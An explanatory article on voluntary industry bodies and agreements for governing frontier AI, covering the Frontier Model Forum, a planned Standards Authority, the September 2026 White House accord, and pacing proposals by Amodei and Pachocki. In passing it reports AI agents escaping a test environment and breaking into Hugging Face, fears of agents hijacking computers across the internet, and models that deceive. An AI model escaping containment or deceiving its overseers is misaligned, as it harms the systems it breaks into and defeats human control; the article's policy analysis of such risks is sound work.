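# Voluntary industry bodies for governing advanced AI, and the problem of companies that do not join

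## What an industry consortium is and what it can require

An industry consortium is an organisation that competing firms voluntarily join to set, share or police common rules. Banks, chemical makers and film studios have all run such bodies, and since 2016 the companies that build advanced AI have been setting up their own. The rules under discussion cover matters such as how to test a model before release, whom to warn when a model behaves dangerously, and which outsiders may inspect the work. A consortium's authority comes from its members' consent, so it has none over a non-member, meaning a developer that the rules would cover if it joined.

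A dispute in September 2026 shows the problem of companies that do not join. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning that it builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the frontier developers of democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. A company that slows down may lose customers and its technical lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced himself from it, writing that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace and can take its own steps to do so, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). No law required Meta to slow down, and its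 rivals could not order it to. Meta could overtake them if they slowed down without it, but no company would slow down if they all waited for Meta.

### The main bodies and agreements

Seven names recur in the debate over how AI developers should govern themselves.

- The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, and it publishes recommended practices together with universities and civil-society groups.
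- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit for safety research and best practices that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), and its director, Meserole (2026), counted Amazon and Meta as members too by June 2026.
- The 2023 White House commitments are promises on testing, security and transparency that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, and the White House (2024) was still adding signatures a year later.
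- The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are promises, at first by sixteen companies, to publish safety frameworks that include the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model.
- The EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.
- The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).
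- The White House accord of September 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits that President Trump signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The 2023 and 2024 commitments and the accord are lists of promises with no membership organisation behind them. They raise the same problem as a consortium because they do not bind companies that do not sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder both attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

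### How a rule can bind a firm

A safety rule can bind a firm through a public promise, a contract, the conditions of membership, pressure from a gatekeeper, or a statute. The first three bind only firms that have agreed to them, while gatekeepers and statutes can also reach non-members.

A public promise is the easiest of these to make and to drop. Anthropic made one in September 2026, when Amodei committed the company to giving a team of independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. (An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices.) Companies keep such promises mostly because breaking them would be embarrassing in front of staff, customers and journalists. Breaking them also carries some legal risk, at least in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers.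 But Amodei could promise only for Anthropic, and he called on governments to require the same access at the other frontier developers.

A contract gives the other parties the right to sue over a breach. The nearest thing among AI developers is an agreement on sharing safety information, which all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, so the agreement seems to set the terms on which firms exchange information more than any duty to exchange it. A developer outside the Forum is not a party to the agreement and has no obligations under it.

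A consortium can also set conditions for joining and staying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, for instance, lists evidence that a firm can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, public acknowledgement of the risks, and willingness to contribute to the Forum's work. The final sanction for breaking such conditions is expulsion, and its force depends entirely on what the firm would lose. A developer expelled from the Forum could still sell its models, whereas a lawyer expelled from the bar can no longer practise, because the law reserves that work for the bar's members.

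Gatekeepers, by contrast, can impose rules on firms that have not joined anything. A gatekeeper is a supplier, insurer, buyer or distributor that a firm needs and that can refuse to deal with those who break the rules. Mortgage lenders are an everyday example. In many places no law requires people to insure their houses against fire, but banks will not lend on an uninsured house, so most owners buy the insurance. For an AI developer, possible gatekeepers include chipmakers, cloud companies, insurers, app stores and large corporate customers.

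How much pressure gatekeepers can put on a developer depends on how much the developer needs them. Meta runs its own data centres and reaches the public through its own apps, so a cloud company or an app store has less power over it than over a small start-up. Meta does buy chips from Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, but none of the accord's four measures concerns whom Nvidia may sell to. Using gatekeepers to apply pressure also carries a legal risk. If rival developers agree to cut off a competitor, or to make suppliers do so, they may be committing a group boycott, which antitrust law can forbid.

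A statute binds every firm it covers, including those that opposed it, and the state can fine or prosecute firms that break it. Amodei's own proposals have been moving toward legislation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this outline voluntarily, but only a law would extend it to a developer that disagrees.

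Statutes have gaps too. A legislature has to pass them, and a government has limited means of enforcing them abroad. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make enforcement abroad harder because copies can keep running in countries where the law does not apply.

### Free riding, and what can be done about it

The usual explanation for why a firm stays outside is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any itself. A shopkeeper who refuses to help pay for a street's night watchman still benefits from the watchman's patrols. Similarly, if four developers spend months on extra tests and the public comes to trust AI products more, a fifth can benefit from that trust without running the tests. Unlike the shopkeeper, it also gains those months on its competitors.

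*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The statement is good evidence of how the race looks from inside the companies. It does not measure how much a company would lose by slowing down alone, and the size of that loss matters a great deal.

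A consortium can respond by offering a benefit only to firms that join and comply, much as motoring clubs tow only their members' cars. The Forum's information sharing is an AI counterpart. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), as well as threats and capabilities of concern. A developer that hears early about an attack on a rival's model can repair its own. This benefit probably justifies joining while membership requires little of a firm, but it is much more doubtful that it would justify delaying a major release by several months.

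The benefits of membership can also attract the wrong firms. If a tourist board lets any hotel display an "approved" sign for a small fee, the hotels with the worst reviews have the most to gain from it, and good hotels will take their signs down once travellers notice who else displays one. Economists call this adverse selection. A lax voluntary scheme tends to attract the least deserving firms because they most need its good name. A consortium that lowers its standards to recruit a reluctant developer may therefore ruin the scheme, even if the developer joins.

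The other remedy is a backstop, a government power to act if the industry's own rules fail or are ignored. The government can use this power on companies that never joined the industry body, which gives them a reason to join. Under the EU's similar arrangement, a developer may decline to sign the Code of Practice, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

The American accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", only raises the possibility of legal requirements. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This gives a company deciding whether to comply little indication of how likely such requirements are.

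### From information sharing to law

These arrangements can be ranked on a single scale by how much they require of a firm and how far anyone else can enforce those requirements.

Information sharing demands relatively little of firms. They tell one another what they have found, and none has to change a product. Frontier Model Forum (2026) extends the idea to government, where a developer may informally brief an agency about a new capability or emerging threat on whatever terms both sides find useful. Incident reporting demands more. According to Frontier Model Forum slides comparing the two, incident reports typically go one way, from industry to an authority, within a fixed period after something has gone wrong.

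A code describes how a firm should behave, for example by testing for dangerous capabilities before release. A technical standard specifies how to test, in enough detail that two testers would get comparable results. The 2023 and 2024 commitments and the White House accord are codes in this sense. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

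On 3 December 2026 the six signatories agreed on their first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Because the standards are internal, each company will apparently write its own. Two companies could meet the January deadline with very different rules, and an auditor who checks each against its own rules could pass them both.

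A self-regulatory organisation goes further by writing and enforcing rules for its members. It is a private body, usually funded by its industry, and can operate with or without government supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which examines brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. FINRA has government backing that a purely private body lacks. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work.

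The founders of the planned Standards Authority modeled it on FINRA. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. No decision on its enforcement powers has been made public. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration. The plan therefore gives the body tasks like FINRA's but, for now, neither of the legal supports that give FINRA power over brokers. Expulsion from the Standards Authority would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or others cared about it.

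The higher an arrangement is on this scale, the greater the burden on its members and the more a firm gains by staying outside. Meta's conduct in September 2026 fits that pattern. Zuckerberg declined to back a coordinated slowdown, then about two weeks later signed the accord, which doesn't limit pace and whose main requirements are staff, an auditor and committee meetings. One company's choices over two weeks don't establish a rule, and Zuckerberg may simply have thought the accord was better policy. But even if many firms sign an agreement that requires little of them, that is weak evidence that they would sign a more burdensome one.

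Law is at the far end, since firms cannot opt out of it. Legal demands can still vary a great deal, as the companies' own proposals show. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of five companies. Anthropic wants a new agency that could test frontier models and block a dangerous release, and Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a regulator should license models. Google would have developers certify their own compliance to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but has not said whether the centre should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects review before release and instead offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

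## The case for letting AI developers set and police common rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's argument for a joint standards body is mostly about timing. Each has proposed some role for government, so they are not, at least in public, offering the body as a permanent substitute for law. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that laws take time to pass while AI advances very quickly. He argued that while governments work on regulation, "AI companies can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

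### What companies can do sooner or better than governments

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and these companies also control the computers needed for large-scale testing. The American government has far fewer such experts and much less computing power. Its testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The British equivalent has about eight times the budget. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a testing body in July 2026, expected industry to pay most of its costs because the body would have to attract the best technical staff and provide enough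 computing power.

However, Congress could fix much of the government's shortage of expertise with more funding. Car makers presumably know their cars better than anyone else does, but the American government still runs its own crash tests. The shortage is a good reason to use the companies' knowledge now, but it does less to justify leaving them in charge permanently.

A consortium can also revise a standard as soon as its members agree. The White House accord suggests how quickly they can act. Six companies signed it on 29 September, and on 3 December they set deadlines for auditors and internal standards. They also agreed that day to announce, before the end of the year, "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on their models, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The controls are meant to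 stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Few legislatures would have got that far in nine weeks. But the companies have so far agreed only on when to announce a timetable for these controls, and a law that took two years might achieve more.

Competing developers can also warn one another about dangers that none of them would publish. Suppose a developer discovers a phrasing that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Publishing it would help criminals, but keeping quiet would leave the other models vulnerable. A private warning would let the other developers protect their models without revealing the phrasing to criminals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that information sharing, joint safety testing and pooled resources could all reduce catastrophic risks, although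 fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies.

The remaining argument is that a common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. A developer that races gains an advantage if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival races, so both race, even if both would prefer to go slowly together. A rule that each trusted the other to keep would let them both slow down.

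Some leading developers seem to want this. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused its own training, and Altman later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. These statements describe what the companies would do under conditions that do not yet exist, so they are easy to make, but they do suggest that the obstacle is partly a lack of trust.

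### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum already handles the private warnings, under its members' 2025 information-sharing agreement. It also publishes technical reports, for example on how to assess a model's dangerous capabilities. Any developer, member or not, can read these reports and use their methods.

The Forum cannot make a member delay a release, accept an inspector or stop a training run. OpenAI, a founding member, belonged to the Forum when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Forum gave OpenAI a channel for telling its rivals what had gone wrong, but OpenAI decided on its own to pause training, and no other member had to do the same.

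### The plan for a Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), an idea that grew out of Hassabis's July proposal, which envisioned government backing. The White House had considered a joint public and private body, but its draft order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the idea. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from the journalist 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting.

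A working group is planning what SAFA would do. Besides its work on testing, incident reports and auditors, SAFA would spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. A promise to test a model thoroughly means little until someone specifies which tests to run and how many. The group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubt that CAISSI has the resources to keep up with frontier models and want SAFA to add to the tests CAISSI already runs, which could duplicate CAISSI's work.

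The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, about becoming chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Other names under discussion for senior posts include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The founders seem to want people whom both parties and safety researchers would trust. But 李 noted that nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list.

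It is also unclear who would belong. SAFA would write the criteria for which models count as frontier models and therefore need evaluation. The planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models, although the standards could cover their models later if they become capable enough. SAFA could declare that a Meta model had crossed its threshold, but, like any consortium, it could not get access to a non-member's model before release without that company's agreement.

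In early December, SAFA still appeared to be a plan. Reports of a "launch" in September described the companies' hopes of opening it by early 2027, and it does not seem to have opened since.

### Amodei's three steps

SAFA's planned tasks mostly concern how carefully companies test and report. Amodei wants companies to also limit how fast they improve their models.

Amodei gives two reasons for having changed his mind about speed. The first is that since roughly the summer of 2026, AI has been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He fears that this could move faster than people can understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network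 of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also cites similar but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as evidence that the fault is not OpenAI's alone.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believes that an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue.

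His plan begins with embedded evaluators, the outside teams with employee-like access that Anthropic has promised to admit. Evaluators from organisations such as METR would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic had begun working with them by November, according to Amodei's second essay.

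The next step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on standards and speed. Embedded evaluators would let each company trust that the others were keeping their word. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, and Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver.

Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order. Anthropic could take the first step alone, but the second depends on its competitors and the third on governments.

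### Pachocki's shared limits

Amodei's September essay left open what a limit on progress would measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not go past them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach some specific milestone.

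Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Researchers then look at the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a passage of n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

The scores come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. OpenAI calculates its score on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score zero.

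The table lists the levels that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* took from Pachocki's essay. The middle column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
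| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Pachocki expects new abilities but does not know which |

The last row shows much of the measure's appeal. Ordinary safety tests look for dangers somebody has already thought of, such as help with making a weapon. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A limit on perplexity could stop development before those abilities appear, even if nobody had predicted them. He also expects that AI-driven research could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely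 to improve.

Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. He did not name a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the essay and said discussing perplexity could help the signatories of the White House accord meet their promise to set standards, Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported.

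Critics soon found problems with the measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that companies divide text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 100 for each. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their models score 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks far more advanced. Several OpenAI employees replied that it would be easy to adjust for this and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. Dividing by characters instead of tokens, for instance, would remove most of the difference.

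Other weaknesses would be harder to repair. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could make a model score worse on the chosen text without weakening it much in ways that matter. A limit on pretraining would also leave companies free to improve the same model through later training. And researchers could keep finding better methods during the slowdown, so progress would jump once it ended. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computers more efficiently. Perplexity would register those gains in pretraining, which a cap on computing power would miss. Neither measure would catch everything, which is presumably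 why Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements".

### What works with few members, and what needs nearly all

A voluntary consortium can do some jobs, but not others, without a reluctant developer. Sharing information works with partial membership. If four out of six developers exchange warnings about attacks, those four are safer, and they miss only the warnings the other two would have sent. Common test methods also work with partial membership, since even two companies that test in the same way can compare results. So does a list of qualified auditors, which companies outside the consortium can use too. A consortium can start these jobs with whoever is willing and let others join later.

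Testing before release is a harder case. Partial membership still does some good, because each developer that tests properly makes its own models safer. But the public is also exposed to models that nobody in the consortium has tested. If one of those could help someone start an epidemic, careful testing of all the others would not prevent it. The problem is worse with an open-weight model, because its developer cannot take back the copies that people have already downloaded.

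A slowdown works only if nearly every developer at the frontier takes part. Suppose the members of a consortium are six months ahead of the nearest outsider and agree to work at half their previous speed. If the outsider continues at full speed, it catches up in a year. If the lead were two months, it would catch up in four months, and an outsider that was already level would pull ahead immediately. The members would then have to give up either the slowdown or their lead. Amodei says coordinated pacing would avoid sacrificing commercial advantage, but this holds only if the companies that could take that advantage also join.

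Developers far behind the frontier matter less at first, so a slowdown only needs to include the few companies that could overtake its members while it lasts. That is still difficult because the group changes as companies catch up and may include firms in China, which is why Amodei's plan has a third step. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also conceded that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

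*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways for developers to stop together when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions, let a single auditor test all their models and all pause if any one failed, or be required by law to test and pause. Pachocki's limits are closest to the agreement made beforehand, and embedded evaluators could do some of the auditor's work. The paper finds the general idea promising but warns of practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

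### Rules that the companies already meet

A company that helps write its own rules can write rules it already satisfies. Part of SAFA's plan raises this suspicion, because the body would set benchmarks for safety promises that its three founders have already made in public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace.

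A rule that companies already meet can still be worth having. A standard that wrote down the founders' current practice would give inspectors something to check and make it more awkward for the founders to cut their testing when a rival was about to release a model. It would do much less about dangers that current practice does not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a common standard at Anthropic's level would leave most of the risk in place.

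The founders' rules might also be too demanding for other companies. A requirement to keep a large testing team costs Google almost nothing extra if it already has one, but it could ruin a small competitor. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Cohere has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right that newcomers can struggle to meet a rule that is easy for the companies that wrote it.

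Pachocki's essay is some evidence that OpenAI wanted more than a rule it already met. OpenAI published figures that it would normally keep secret, and he admitted that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. But he left out the number that would show whether OpenAI itself had to stop. The first version of a rule can also favour its author unintentionally. A limit on perplexity per token would have put Anthropic's models closer to the limit than OpenAI's, and nobody raised this in public until an outsider did.

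Outside evaluators working inside the companies could catch some of these problems, which is a large part of the argument for embedding them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), replies that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties stand behind them. An evaluator from METR who found Anthropic breaking its own rules could report it, and the embarrassment might be enough, but METR could not fine the company or halt a training run. SAFA may yet give its auditors stronger powers. A fair test of its first standards will be whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has to change anything to comply.

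## The case for leaving safety to each company

Mark Zuckerberg replied to Amodei that a company can be careful without a joint body or its rivals' agreement (Zuckerberg, 2026). He posted the reply on X on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared.

### Customers, courts and competition

In Zuckerberg's view, customers already punish careless developers. People will not want an AI agent that ignores their instructions, so a developer loses business if its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their users want. Courts may also make a developer pay for harm that its models cause, a liability Zuckerberg called "significant". He expected trust and alignment to become the main differences between companies' models, so a developer that neglected them would fall behind. He therefore thinks competition makes companies careful, rather than making them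 rush as Amodei fears.

His main evidence was Meta's own conduct. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Its AI division also uses independent evaluators in several areas, and he wrote that "other labs can just do this too". He added that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing toward AI that improves itself.

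The Muse delay shows that a company can sometimes wait without an agreement. But Meta had a commercial reason to wait, since an agent that leaked users' messages would soon have driven those users away. Customers give a company much less reason to prevent harm to other people. An agent that helps its user break into a hospital's computers is doing what the user asked. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out, so it had no customers who could have switched to a safer product. Meta's promise about computing power is also loose, since a company that used 60% of its computing power for customers could still use the other 40% for self-improving AI.

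Zuckerberg also worries about concentrated power. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published in August, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He also argues that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. If a few companies in an industry body decided who could release what, that would seem to be the kind of concentration he fears. That month he told Trump that he opposed plans for an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*.

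The argument works better for software than for biology. A company can repair a program within days of learning about a flaw, but nobody can vaccinate a country that quickly, even if everyone has the same AI. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble with them, though he admits there are few precedents to judge by. That record may be good because making these compounds takes rare skills, which a capable model could supply.

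He also warned in his essay that holding back new models for as little as a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" in the contest with China. This is hard to reconcile with his pride in having delayed Muse for several months. He could answer that a company delays only the products that need it, while a rule would delay safe and unsafe models alike.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia reaches a similar conclusion, mostly because he doubts the danger. Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* quotes him as saying that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Huang told reporters at the White House on 29 September that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", and that companies would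 create technologies for both. The accord he signed that day makes each company responsible for its own technology. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that Amodei wants to slow down, so Huang, like Amodei, has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### The objection from smaller developers

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who made the "cartel" charge, rejects the large companies' plans for a different reason. In a blog post the day after Amodei's essay, he wrote that the dispute was over "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Two days later, he told an investment summit in Toronto that Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should cause concern. He expected solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and wanted countries to coordinate globally (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI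 safety, Cohere CEO says*).

Gomez therefore agrees with Zuckerberg only in part. Both oppose a club of leading laboratories, but Gomez wants public rules instead. In Toronto he praised Trump for opposing self-regulation, but two weeks later Trump praised the big developers' "tremendous self-policing" and signed an accord with six companies. Gomez's company, Cohere, was not among them.

Economists call the tactic that Gomez suspects "raising rivals' costs". If a rule required a testing and audit team that cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $100 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the team, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule even though it would also have to pay. Real costs may be higher. The American Conservative reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five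 years to act as an evaluator.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this idea to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Anthropic accepts the burden voluntarily and then asks governments to impose it on competitors. The newspaper cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because they could sell illegally while the shops were closed. Il Foglio argues that Amodei acts as both. But a mixed motive does not make a rule bad, since a ban on Sunday sales has the same effect on drinking whoever lobbied for it.

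Developers of open-weight models also worry about rules they could not follow. A company can watch for misuse and cut off users when its model runs on its own servers, but not when other people run copies of a model it has published. A duty to monitor models after release could amount to a ban on publishing them. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst has defended open releases as a way to avoid "tech oligarchy control", according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Nearly every big AI company signed the open letter supporting open models that BetaKit describes, including OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies planning the Standards Authority. Anthropic was the major exception.

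Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, responds to the open-weight objection by arguing that a law cannot both let anyone publish any model they like and prevent catastrophes. This seems right for models that could help cause a catastrophe, but it does not establish which models those are. Exempting small companies would also not address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers had a similar complaint in August about the White House, which was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private.

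### The White House accord

Zuckerberg got much of what he wanted in the accord of 29 September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation he had the week before with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang, who helped gather support, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect and said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

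The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes it at length. The accord opens with almost exactly Zuckerberg's position, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then commits to four "layers of controls and audits".

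1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the controls.
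4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But financial auditors work from accounting standards that apply to every company they examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single method of testing. An auditor could therefore report that a company's safeguards all work without considering whether it has enough of them.

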